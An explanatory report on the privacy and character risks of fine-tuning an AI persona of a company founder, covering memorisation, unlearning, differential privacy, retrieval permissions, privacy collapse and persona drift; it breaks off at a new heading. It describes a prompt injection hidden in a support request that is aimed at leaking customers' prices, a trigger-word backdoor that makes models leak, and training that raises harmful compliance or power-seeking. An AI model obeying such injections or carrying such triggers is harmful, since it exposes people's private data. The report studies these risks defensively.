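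The more obvious remedy is to delete sensitive details from the text before training. Software for this looks for names, addresses and similar items, and Lukas and colleagues cite one system that found 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers. Most of these tools would leave "£310 a month, no lower" in the text, because a price is not a personal detail.

### Details that the model never had to write

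A customer's name in an incoming message can leave traces in the model, even though the training loss counts only the tokens in Joan's replies. Training adjusts the weights that process the message as well as those that produce the reply.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Ruiz and colleagues tested this with three sets of documents. One contained about 30,000 synthetic financial texts for a model to classify. The other two came from a Munich hospital. The model extracted medical facts from 2,553 pathology reports and wrote follow-up plans for 26,306 discharge summaries. Personal details appeared only in the inputs, never in the target answers. The researchers then gave the model the 50 tokens before a person's name and checked whether it continued with the name. In a second version, they also supplied the name's first letter.

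They concluded that fine-tuned models do memorise such details, and the models did give the names higher probabilities after training. But few details came out directly. On the discharge summaries, Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. With the first letter as a hint, the count rose from 25 to 91, but in both cases it included only 15 different names. On the financial texts, the share of details recovered rose from 10.0% to 11.3%. The untuned model had never seen the hospital's records, so its correct answers were presumably guesses at common names. Training on thousands of German hospital records would probably raise the probabilities of German surnames even without memorisation. The study gives Quayside a reason to remove customers' names from the incoming messages, but doesn't show that most of them would leak.

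How often a name appeared in the discharge summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. This seems to conflict with the results of Noor and colleagues, but their models had to write the planted details as answers, while many of the most frequent names in the hospital's documents were in page headers that were irrelevant to the task. Repetition probably does more harm when the repeated item helps the model get its answers right, as a price in Joan's replies does.

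The type of task had no clear effect on leakage. Earlier research had found that models memorised more when they learned to write text than when they learned to classify it, but in this study models trained on the classification task leaked most. The comparison is weak because each task used different documents, and the synthetic financial texts were full of placeholder names such as "John Doe". Larger models produced more names even before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

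The researchers also compared four defences. Differential privacy adds noise during training. Unlearning trains the finished model to give chosen names lower probabilities, and regularisation does much the same during fine-tuning. Preference training uses pairs of texts, one with the personal details and one with them masked, to train the finished model to favour the masked one. The table gives the number of names recovered from the discharge summaries using the first-letter hint, followed by the number of different names in brackets. The task score measures how closely the follow-up plans matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

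| Training | Names, 1B model | Task score, 1B | Names, 8B model | Task score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 25 (15) | 0.52 | 83 (41) | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning, no defence | 91 (15) | 0.71 | 48 (29) | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 30 (11) | 0.70 | 50 (29) | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 31 (13) | 0.67 | 51 (22) | 0.64 |
| Regularisation | 6,841 (142) | 0.68 | Not tested | Not tested |
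| Preference training | 31 (13) | 0.71 | 3 (3) | 0.70 |

Regularisation made leakage much worse. The other three defences look equally good on the small model, but the 91 in the second row came from an unlucky run. Over five runs the undefended model averaged 46, and the best defence reduced that by about 40%. Only preference training helped the larger model much, but it teaches a model to withhold names that may still be in its weights.

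### One person's records affect another's

Suppose Wexcombe Marina's manager asks Quayside to remove his emails, and Quayside trains a new adapter without them. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, found that removing one person's data and retraining can expose somebody else's. They inserted Enron email addresses into encyclopedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text, deleted the addresses that came out from the training data, and trained again from the same starting point. The deleted addresses stopped appearing, but the same prompts now produced new ones. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deletion and retraining.

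Chance differences between training runs did not explain this. Five models that the researchers retrained on the full data produced fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had been close to coming out from the start, since the original model could already predict them more easily than addresses that never came out.

Adding records had a larger effect. The researchers trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on 20% and so on, keeping all the earlier addresses each time. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses leaked more of the ones that both models had trained on. For one group of addresses, leakage rose about 7.5-fold. The extra addresses seem to increase leakage because they share pieces with the old ones. In a related experiment, 177 addresses became extractable only after further training on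 other text. When the researchers removed the passages with overlapping names and repeated that training, only ten of the 177 became extractable.

So a test of Quayside's persona is valid only for the version tested. If the firm adds a year of new email, or removes someone's email, it needs to repeat the test for everyone whose details remain.

### Why deletion is hard once the weights have changed

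If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$ of fine-tuning, each step has roughly the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell(x_t, \theta_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the batch of examples used at that step, $\nabla \ell$ is the direction that increases the loss on them fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The size and direction of the step depend on $\theta_t$, and so on every example that came before. If the Wexcombe email was in step 40, it changed the starting point for step 41, and through that for every later step. Quayside could record the change made at step 40 and subtract it at the end, but all the later steps would still be the ones that followed from having seen the email.

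Retraining without the email avoids the problem, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large shared model. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods that need less computation and adjust the finished weights until the model stops producing the item. These methods are harder to verify, because a model that no longer gives the price when asked may still contain it in a form that is harder to extract.

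In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether later fine-tuning could bring such information back. They trained models on 3,000 names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then continued training on unrelated encyclopedia text until the models recalled fewer of the pairs. GPT-2 Medium's forgetting was incomplete, as it still gave 42 of the 100 addresses kept for scoring when asked directly.

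The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own guesses. They had it generate email addresses for a list of people, kept the 50 to which it gave the highest probability, and trained a new adapter on those, without giving it any real private records. Across six models of about 0.1 to 4 billion parameters, the number of correct addresses rose by 6 to 21 out of 100. GPT-2 Medium went from 42 to 63. It still gained about 15 when the extra training used only people who were not in its earlier training data and none of the generated addresses matched a correct answer.

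The 21 extra addresses depended on the model having seen the 100 pairs earlier. Li and colleagues tested whether the extra training had only taught it how Enron wrote its addresses by putting the same adapters on a matching model that had never trained on the pairs. That model got 13 addresses right both before and after, presumably ones that anyone could have worked out from the name.

The effect has limits that matter for Quayside. It weakened sharply when the researchers paired names with random values, and a price is closer to a random value than to an address built from someone's name. It almost disappeared after an unlearning method aimed directly at the pairs. One such model went from 71.0 to 71.3, and a more heavily treated one stayed at 32. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and read its token probabilities. A customer chatting with the persona can't do that, but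 a vendor or anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can.

Ordinary business use could create similar conditions by accident, because a vendor that updates a persona every few months repeatedly fine-tunes it on material much like the old material. If the vendor had "deleted" an email by training the model on other things until it stopped reproducing the email, a later update might bring some of the text back.

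### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in a single record, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

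The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions, typically one in 100,000 or less. The guarantee covers the weights and anything someone later computes from them, including the persona's replies.

Suppose a model trained without the Wexcombe email would, by luck, answer a certain question with "£310" once in 10,000 tries. With ε = 1, adding the email can multiply that rate by at most $e^1$, about 2.7, so the price would appear fewer than three times in 10,000. With ε = 8, the maximum multiplier is $e^8$, about 2,981, so the price could appear in almost 30% of answers under the guarantee. The real figure may be far lower, but a promise of "differential privacy" with ε = 8 rules out very little by itself.

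The guarantee also gets weaker when several records contain the same fact. If $k$ records mention the price, the multiplier for all of them together is $e^{k\varepsilon}$ (and δ grows as well). With ε = 1 and eight emails, that is again 2,981. With ten emails it is about 22,000, and the bound no longer rules out anything in this example. Lukas and colleagues distinguish between protecting the people who contributed the data and protecting the people it is about. If eight colleagues write about Joan's illness, the method hides whether any one of them wrote about it, but the model may still reveal the illness. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, give the same warning about exact and near-duplicate documents.

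Quayside could define a record more broadly, for instance as all the correspondence with one customer. The guarantee would then cover every email about Wexcombe together, but each record would make up more of the training data, so training would need more noise to hide it.

The usual training method, DP-SGD, computes the adjustment that each example would make to the weights, shrinks any that exceed a set size, and adds random noise to the total. In practice it often leaks less than its formal guarantee allows. Noor and colleagues used it with ε = 5 and recovered none of their planted details from any of the four models, even details that appeared 50 times, for which the formal bound is too large to be useful. Shrinking the adjustments without adding noise delayed leakage in two models but increased it in Gemma-3-1B, from 62% to 83% at 50 copies. With ε = 8, Lukas and colleagues reduced recovery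 from 23% to 3% for the human rights cases and from 7% to 2% for the Enron emails.

The noise that hides individual documents also makes the model worse. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing would get about 33%. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that privacy settings strong enough to stop memorisation removed most of the gains from fine-tuning. A persona has to pick up one person's habits from a limited number of her documents, and the noise will tend to hide those habits too.

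If a vendor says its base model is already private, that guarantee covers the data used to train the base model, not Joan's documents. Google DeepMind's VaultGemma, for example, was trained from the start with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of text. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it still reproduced 46% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) also concede in *VaultGemma* that the model is less useful than models trained without such protection. Google's tests found no memorisation of the original training data, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the tests probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised.

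NIST, the US standards institute, has published guidelines to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy. A claim means little until the vendor gives ε and δ, explains what it counts as one record, and confirms that the guarantee covers the fine-tuning, not only the base model.

### Weights or a document store?

A document store can limit what each reader sees. When an engineer questions the CTO persona, the search can leave out documents the engineer isn't allowed to open, so their text never enters the prompt. Fine-tuned weights can't be filtered this way, because every user of the persona gets the same ones. Quayside could train separate adapters for separate audiences, but each audience would still have access to everything its adapter had memorised. Deletion is also more reliable in a store, provided the firm finds every summary and related document that reveals the price.

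Retrieval can sometimes make a leak more likely. If the Wexcombe email has the wrong label, a question about discounts will retrieve it, and the persona can quote the exact price on the first attempt. A fine-tuned model that had seen the email once would probably not reproduce it. A store protects secrets only if its permissions are right, and in most companies nobody has checked the permissions on old folders for years.

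The most common mistake is to give the persona one account that can read everything and rely on instructions to stop it from revealing secrets. The search should instead use the permissions of the person asking, so that a sales persona writing to a customer can retrieve only what that customer is allowed to see. Separate memory banks, such as those Personal AI sells, partly enforce this limit. Keeping private material out of the prompt also protects better than instructions against privacy collapse, in which harmless fine-tuning makes a model more likely to disclose private information from its prompt.

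Retrieved files can also contain instructions that cause a persona to reveal secrets, however the files are labeled. A language model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Someone could send Quayside a support request containing a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it to include other customers' prices in its reply. If the persona later retrieves that request along with a price list, it may comply. Engineers call this prompt injection. Filtering out suspicious text catches some attempts, but it is safer to keep secrets away from any persona that reads messages from strangers, or to prevent it from sending anything out without a person's approval.

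For Quayside, this suggests putting facts in the store and using fine-tuning, if at all, for style. The examples for the adapter could come from Joan's talks and published posts, which contain nothing confidential. The adapter would then reproduce her public manner better than the way she writes to colleagues. That is a real loss for a CTO persona, but a small one compared with the risk of training on nine years of email.

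### What model providers promise

With either method, Joan's documents pass through the systems of the company that runs the model. OpenAI has promised since March 2023 not to train its own models on data customers send through its API (the connection other software uses) unless they agree. It has normally deleted that data after 30 days, but it keeps files uploaded for fine-tuning until the customer deletes them. Microsoft has made a similar promise about training for its Azure service and said that only the customer who creates a fine-tuned model can use it.

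A provider that promises not to train on a document can still keep it for weeks, and a court can make the provider keep it for longer. In May 2025, a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from many API customers. That obligation lasted until September. Terms also differ between business and personal accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans to let it train on their chats, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed, but did not change its business terms. An employee at Quayside who pastes Joan's emails into a personal account may therefore be sharing them on terms that the company never accepted.

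If Joan uses a persona vendor, the vendor's terms apply as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's promise binds only OpenAI, so it does not stop a vendor that uses its models from storing her archive, training a shared model on it or passing it to someone else. She needs both companies' current terms, and the vendor's should specify whether it may use her documents to improve its product for other customers.

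## Can harmless training make a persona careless with secrets?

A persona can disclose a secret it never memorised. Retrieval and memory stores put private material into the prompt so that the model can use some of it, but the model must keep the rest out of its reply. Fine-tuning can make the model worse at this even when the training examples contain no secrets.

Suppose the manager of Wexcombe Marina tells Joan by email that he will pay an invoice late because he is having a heart operation. Quayside's table lets the sales persona read this email, since it may see any thread with the customer it is writing to. If the persona writes to the manager, it can wish him well and offer more time. If it writes to the marina's accounts department about the same invoice, it should mention the new payment date but not the operation. A document filter can't make that distinction, because the persona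 needs the same email for both messages.

### Contextual privacy

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where it was shared. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the theory's five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it may be passed on. In the Wexcombe case, the information is about the manager's health, Quayside is the sender, and the manager shared the information only to explain a delay. The same sentence becomes inappropriate when the recipient is his colleagues instead of him.

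Contextual privacy means following such norms, and language models are not very good at it even before a customer trains them. Fu and colleagues simulated 125 office tasks, each typically containing four items the agent had to pass on and four it should have withheld. The nine models they tested disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. One of the researchers' examples is revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation, and £310 is Quayside's walk-away price. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its disclosure rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of necessary items it passed on from 93% to 81%.

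How often an agent leaks information depends heavily on the model it runs on. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 newer agents on 117 tasks involving a user's calendar, messages and other applications. Twelve of them leaked something in more than half of the tasks. The researchers had searched for tasks that provoke leaks, so these rates don't predict everyday use, but they are still useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of tasks and included everything it needed to in 81%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98% and included everything it needed to in 97%.

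### What privacy collapse means

Anmol Goel also led the main study of how fine-tuning affects this ability. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, define privacy collapse as a rise in leaks after harmless fine-tuning, while the model's ordinary test scores stay about the same. Formally, it occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[P_{\text{ft}}(L=1 \mid C) - P_{\text{base}}(L=1 \mid C)\big] > \tau$$

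and

$$|\text{Perf}(M_{\text{ft}}) - \text{Perf}(M_{\text{base}})| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is a situation in which the model has access to sensitive information, and $L=1$ means the model discloses it inappropriately. The first line compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and averages the difference over many situations. If the base model leaks in 9% of them and the fine-tuned model in 94%, the difference is 0.85. In the second line, $\text{Perf}$ is the combined score on standard tests of ability and safety, and $\varepsilon$ (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy) is the largest change that still counts as stable. Goel and colleagues don't set values for $\tau$ or $\varepsilon$, so whether a small rise qualifies is a matter of judgement.

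The second condition explains why they call this a silent failure. A vendor that runs the usual tests after training Joan's persona would see nothing wrong.

### An assistant that asks and one that doesn't

To find out what causes the collapse, the researchers compared two versions of the same training data. They had GPT-4o mini produce 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, with two replies to each. In one version, the assistant asks before it opens emails, files or logs that the user has not mentioned. In the other, it uses whatever it can access. For example, a user asks for a reminder of his last appointment. Both replies give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The cautious assistant then offers more help, while the other mentions that he had been discussing his back pain and that it has found articles about it.

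The researchers trained copies of six models on each version and tested them on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios about sharing information. In one, a bank manager asks an agent to send his son some insights on savings growth for a school project, and the notes the agent consults contain a customer's balance. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model made the right choice.

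| Model | Before training | Trained not to ask | Trained to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues report that scores fell by a relative average of 70.2% for the models trained not to ask, and by 98.1% for the worst, GPT-4o mini. They put the fall for the cautious versions at under 1.5%, but by their own scores three of the six fell by 14–17%. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind. Training a model not to ask still does far more damage, since GPT-4o scored 11.9% after that training and 79.3% after the cautious training.

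The training data was not entirely harmless. GPT-4o mini was told to write replies that seem helpful but cross a boundary, for instance by using an email from another conversation, and to name the norm that each reply broke. It was also told to avoid anything illegal or obviously malicious. So the experiment shows that training on small intrusions in office work can make a model accept serious ones elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about training on data in which nobody oversteps.

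The test also exaggerates what a customer would see. On PrivacyLens, the researchers asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it was acceptable to include the sensitive item in the message. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 1.6% means the model answered yes almost every time. A model that had only become more agreeable would get the same score as one that had lost its sense of privacy. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *PrivacyAlign* that the original work on PrivacyLens had already found a gap between how models answer questions about privacy and how they act.

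A second test, CIMemories, is closer to a persona's work. The model writes a message with a long profile of the user in its memory, and another model judges whether the message gives away anything it shouldn't. On 100 of these tasks, performance fell by an average of 15%. In one task, a user whose professional licence had been suspended wanted to ask a team lead for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 wrote a polite request that mentioned a changed work schedule, while the fine-tuned version brought up the "licensing situation". About three quarters of the leaks from the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 involved stored identifiers that the message did not need, mostly home addresses, and the rest gave too much medical or legal detail.

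### Support chats, personal details and code

Goel and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 examples from each of several existing data sets. These results are more relevant to Quayside because nobody wrote the examples to cross a boundary. The table gives the relative fall in PrivacyLens scores.

| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
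| Code that prints its internal variables | 20.2% | 18.8% |
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same conversations with demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same conversations with demographic and financial details added | 28.5% | 24.2% |

School maths problems, which served as a control, caused a fall of only 1.7%.

The added personal details were synthetic profiles, such as one of a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee that listed his salary and savings. The assistant never misused these details in the training examples, but their presence alone made the fall larger. The effect does not simply grow with the amount of personal data, however. In GPT-4o mini, the fall was smaller with both demographic and financial details than with demographic details alone.

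The strangest result is the one for code. The researchers had a model rewrite Python programs to log every variable and every step, as programmers do when debugging. Their guess is that a model trained on this code learns to treat all available information as fit to display, including a person's private data. They don't report training a model on the same programs without the logging, so ordinary code might have a similar effect.

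The evidence is also clearer for GPT-4o mini than for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini lost about 14% even when Goel and colleagues trained it to ask permission, so the content of the data may explain only a little of its 19–24% losses here. GPT-4o mini lost only about 2% after the same permission training, so its losses of 17–33% after training on these data sets are much harder to attribute to fine-tuning in general.

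To check whether standard tests would miss the failure, the researchers ran two on the models trained on support and emotional conversations. Scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of general knowledge, held steady or improved. The researchers did not report these checks for the models trained not to ask, which had by far the largest falls on PrivacyLens. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes a similar hidden change, in which memorised email addresses became easier to extract after training on harmless facts.

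A dishonest supplier could hide the problem even from a privacy test. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained models to use information freely only when the user's message began with a trigger word. The models leaked more private information when the word was present but otherwise protected it normally.

### What changes inside the model

A language model computes its answer in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Goel and colleagues converted the activations at each of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers into token probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. They then compared the probabilities of the safe and leaky answers in 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. The original model showed little preference in the early layers, then strongly favoured withholding the information near the end. The model trained not to ask showed almost no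 preference until the last layers, where it favoured sharing.

They then looked for the direction in the activations that separates safe replies from leaky ones. If $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, the direction is the difference between two averages:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{safe}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{leaky}]$$

The researchers measured how similar the direction of $v$ was in the original and fine-tuned models. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. The score stayed close to 1 in every layer for common-sense questions, but for privacy it fell sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the last layer.

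Goel and colleagues conclude that training overwrote the model's privacy norms but left its general abilities intact. Alternatively, the model may still recognise private information but have become readier to do what the user wants. *DataShield* (2026) reports that pattern for harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B still distinguished them from harmless ones internally, but it was more inclined to comply with them. The difference matters to a firm that already has a fine-tuned persona, because a clear instruction might restore a norm that the model still represents, but probably not one that training has overwritten. Goel and colleagues don't report testing such an instruction on their fine-tuned models.

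### Two partial remedies

The direction $v$ can also help find risky training examples. The researchers multiplied each example's activations by $v$, number by number, and added up the results. A strongly negative total means the example pushes the model away from safe replies. The examples with the lowest totals tended to be personal conversations with a sympathetic assistant. A conversation about feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train scored −4.4, while a dry exchange about Apple Watch icons scored −0.7.

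The researchers removed the worst tenth of the emotional conversations and trained again. The drop on PrivacyLens shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1 mini, so more than half of the drop remained. They don't say what removing a random tenth would have done. OpenAI doesn't give customers its models' activations, so the scores presumably came from Llama. If so, a small firm could use a free model to screen training data for a commercial one.

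The other remedy was to mix in examples of the cautious assistant. GPT-4o mini lost 98.1% when all its examples came from the assistant that doesn't ask, 92.6% when 90% did, 82.0% when 75% did, and 65.0% when half did. Even with an equal mixture, it made the right choice in fewer than a third of the scenarios. For Quayside, cautious examples might be replies in which Joan says she will check with Wexcombe before sharing its figures. Someone would have to write most of them.

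Training can also make models more careful with secrets. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people to judge pairs of replies from AI agents for leaks and missing information, then used the judgements to reward small open models during training. The models improved on the researchers' own test and on existing ones. People agreed on whether a reply leaked something only 78% of the time, which limits how exact any standard based on such judgements can be.

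Another option is to check each message before it goes out, without changing the model's weights. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that first considers who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This reduced privacy failures by 53 to 80%, but made the agent less useful, to a degree that varied between models. Goel and Gurevych cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points with three simple measures, and their agents also completed more of the tasks.

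### Examples in the prompt

Goel and colleagues tried to cause the same collapse without training, by giving the model a prompt with examples of the assistant that doesn't ask. They tested 32, 64, 128 and 256 examples and found no statistically significant loss on either privacy test, so the harm seems to come from changing the weights.

This is a good reason to try prompting before fine-tuning. A persona that gets its style from samples in the prompt should be about as discreet as its base model, which may still leak too often for Quayside's purposes. The comparison is not exact, since the fine-tuned models were trained on 3,000 examples, and a test that finds no significant loss can miss a small one. Samples also make every prompt longer, by about 38,000 tokens for 256 of Joan's emails if they average 150 tokens each. As with an adapter's training examples, the samples should come from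 her published posts and talks.

### Booking support with customers' details left in

*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, by Choudhari and Singh, is the work closest to Quayside's business. They presented it at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from booking support. One version of the data kept customers' personal details, a second removed them, and a third kept them but swapped the roles in the conversation.

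They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of prompts that a safe model should refuse. On average, the base models gave strong refusals 42.6% of the time, but the rate fell to single digits after fine-tuning. The damage was worst when the training data contained personal details. Models trained on that data also leaked personal details in a double-digit percentage of their harmful answers, and gave away sensitive identifiers when asked philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

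These leaks occurred in models trained on personal details, which suggests memorisation, whereas in the privacy collapse that Goel and colleagues measured, the model gives away something in its prompt. The two studies also had different safety results, since the models in *Privacy Collapse* kept their scores on AgentHarm. Either the different models or the different tests could explain this. If a vendor builds personas on small open models, the damage may not be limited to privacy.

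Choudhari and Singh recommend removing personal details from the training data for safety as well as legal reasons. For Quayside, that would mean removing marina staff's names and phone numbers, and remarks such as the one about the heart operation. Removing these details would not prevent privacy collapse by itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests on existing data sets, only the maths problems did little harm, and the emotional conversations caused a large fall even before anyone added personal details.

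### How far this applies to Joan's archive

None of these studies trained a model on a real founder's archive, so any forecast for Quayside is an inference. Nine years of Joan's email and code would contain much of what Goel and colleagues found risky, including support conversations, sympathetic messages to staff, personal details and programs full of logging. As the founder, she can also read everything in the company and rarely has to ask before using it, so her replies may look much like those of the assistant that doesn't ask.

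On the other hand, Joan has written to dozens of marinas without telling any of them what the others pay. A model trained on those emails might learn discretion from her if the training prompts include the information she withheld. If the training data contains only the incoming messages and her answers, nothing in it shows that she left anything out.

Goel and colleagues used the models that were open to fine-tuning at the time, and most will soon be unavailable. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may resist the effect better or worse, and the percentages above don't show which.

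Quayside could check its own persona with a small test. It would write about 100 situations, each with one fact that the reply must include and one that it must leave out, such as the new payment date and the operation. It would then give the base model and the fine-tuned persona the same situations, documents and system prompt, and count how often each fact appears in their replies. It needs both counts because a persona that says nothing useful would never leak. With 100 situations, a rise in leaks from 10% to 30% would be hard to explain by chance, but a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance.

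## Does the persona keep the same character?

A persona can lose other habits besides discretion. Suppose Quayside's CTO persona at first answers engineers much as Joan would, bluntly and with a reason, but some months later they notice that it no longer sounds like her. This is usually called *persona drift*, but the term covers three different events. Quayside may have fine-tuned the model again and changed its character along with its knowledge. The persona may start every session in character and lose it as the conversation goes on. Or Joan may have changed her mind while the persona stayed the same. Detecting each one takes a different comparison, so a test for one can easily miss the others.

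| What changed | Comparison that reveals it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, during training | Its answers before and after training | Different training examples, or training fewer layers |
| The persona, during a session | Its answers early and late in the session | Repeating or correcting its instructions |
| The founder | The persona's answers and the founder's current ones | Newer documents |

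### Side effects of training

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in areas the training didn't cover, as with the loss of privacy norms after harmless fine-tuning. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. In 2025 Betley's group showed more generally that a little fine-tuning in a narrow context can change behaviour in new contexts.

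Insecure code is suspicious training data, but training for traits that few people would object to can also have side effects. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on 50 sample replies showing a single trait, such as cooperation, and then measured 23 other traits. Training for cooperation made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, and more punitive, by 0.62. Training for a taste for risk also raised compliance with harmful requests, by 0.65, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. These are the worst examples. Across all the methods tested for bringing out a trait, the average side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended change.

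A founder's archive is full of such traits. Joan has taken risks for nine years, and her emails presumably show it. They also describe a human life, with tiredness, enthusiasm and a family. A model that learns to write as Joan also learns to claim that life as its own. Hunter and colleagues found that models trained to claim sentience often became more power-seeking. It is unknown whether imitating a particular person has the same effect, but it would be worth including a few questions to test for it.

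Predicting the side effects is hard. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast them, and its best forecasts had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the results, where 1 would mean the right order throughout and 0 no relation. The side effects of the same training on other models were a much better predictor, at 0.71. Telling a model in its system prompt to show the trait also causes side effects, and these had a correlation of 0.58 with the results of training. Before paying for training, Quayside could therefore run a cheap test by describing Joan's character in a prompt and checking the result for unwanted traits.

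Some of the movement was unrelated to the chosen trait. Whatever trait the researchers trained it for, Qwen3.5-9B tended to move towards its base model, the version that existed before its developer trained it to act as an assistant.

### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found more order when they followed a single trait from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice, for example, and counted unsafe answers about medicine and about home repairs. Across models and most training settings, the two rates followed roughly one line:

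$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers that show the trait on the subject of the training data, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share on another subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts percentages to a scale where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast the trait spreads.

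The values $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$ are invented for illustration. If training brings the trait to 84% of answers in its own subject, the formula gives $-0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1$ for the other subject, or 54% of answers. If the vendor trains more lightly and reaches only 50%, the trait appears in 31% of answers in the other subject. Lighter training limits the spread, but only because it teaches less of the trait.

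Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, don't do much to confine a habit to its subject either. In the largest model, the slopes for LoRA adapters and for full training differed by at most 0.13. Training only three of the model's last layers worked better for unsafe advice, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28 in the same model. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service usually can't choose the layers, though a vendor that trains open models can.

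Excessive flattery spread almost completely to other topics. Whichever layers the researchers trained, a model that flattered people in 60% of its answers to legal questions would also do so in roughly 60% of its answers about finance or sport. This result should worry Quayside most, because sales email contains a lot of flattery. If the company trains one adapter on Joan's letters to customers and uses it for all three personas, the CTO persona may start to praise bad designs.

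It is less clear why a habit sometimes stays in the context where it was trained. Zhao and Wu (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a shared default persona that influences its behaviour everywhere, and local personas for particular contexts. The effects of training spread widely if it changes the default, but mostly stay local if it changes only a local persona. They fine-tuned 120 models and found that earlier training under the default context could make later training in other contexts spread further. If they are right, a vendor that first tunes a general "Quayside model" and then tunes each role on top of it may make habits more likely to spread between roles. Separate adapters trained from an untouched base model seem safer.

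Training may also damage a model's ability to play roles at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on narrow, harmful data weakens a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Because the proposal concerns harmful data, it gives a firm training on ordinary email only slight reason for concern.

### Measuring the shift

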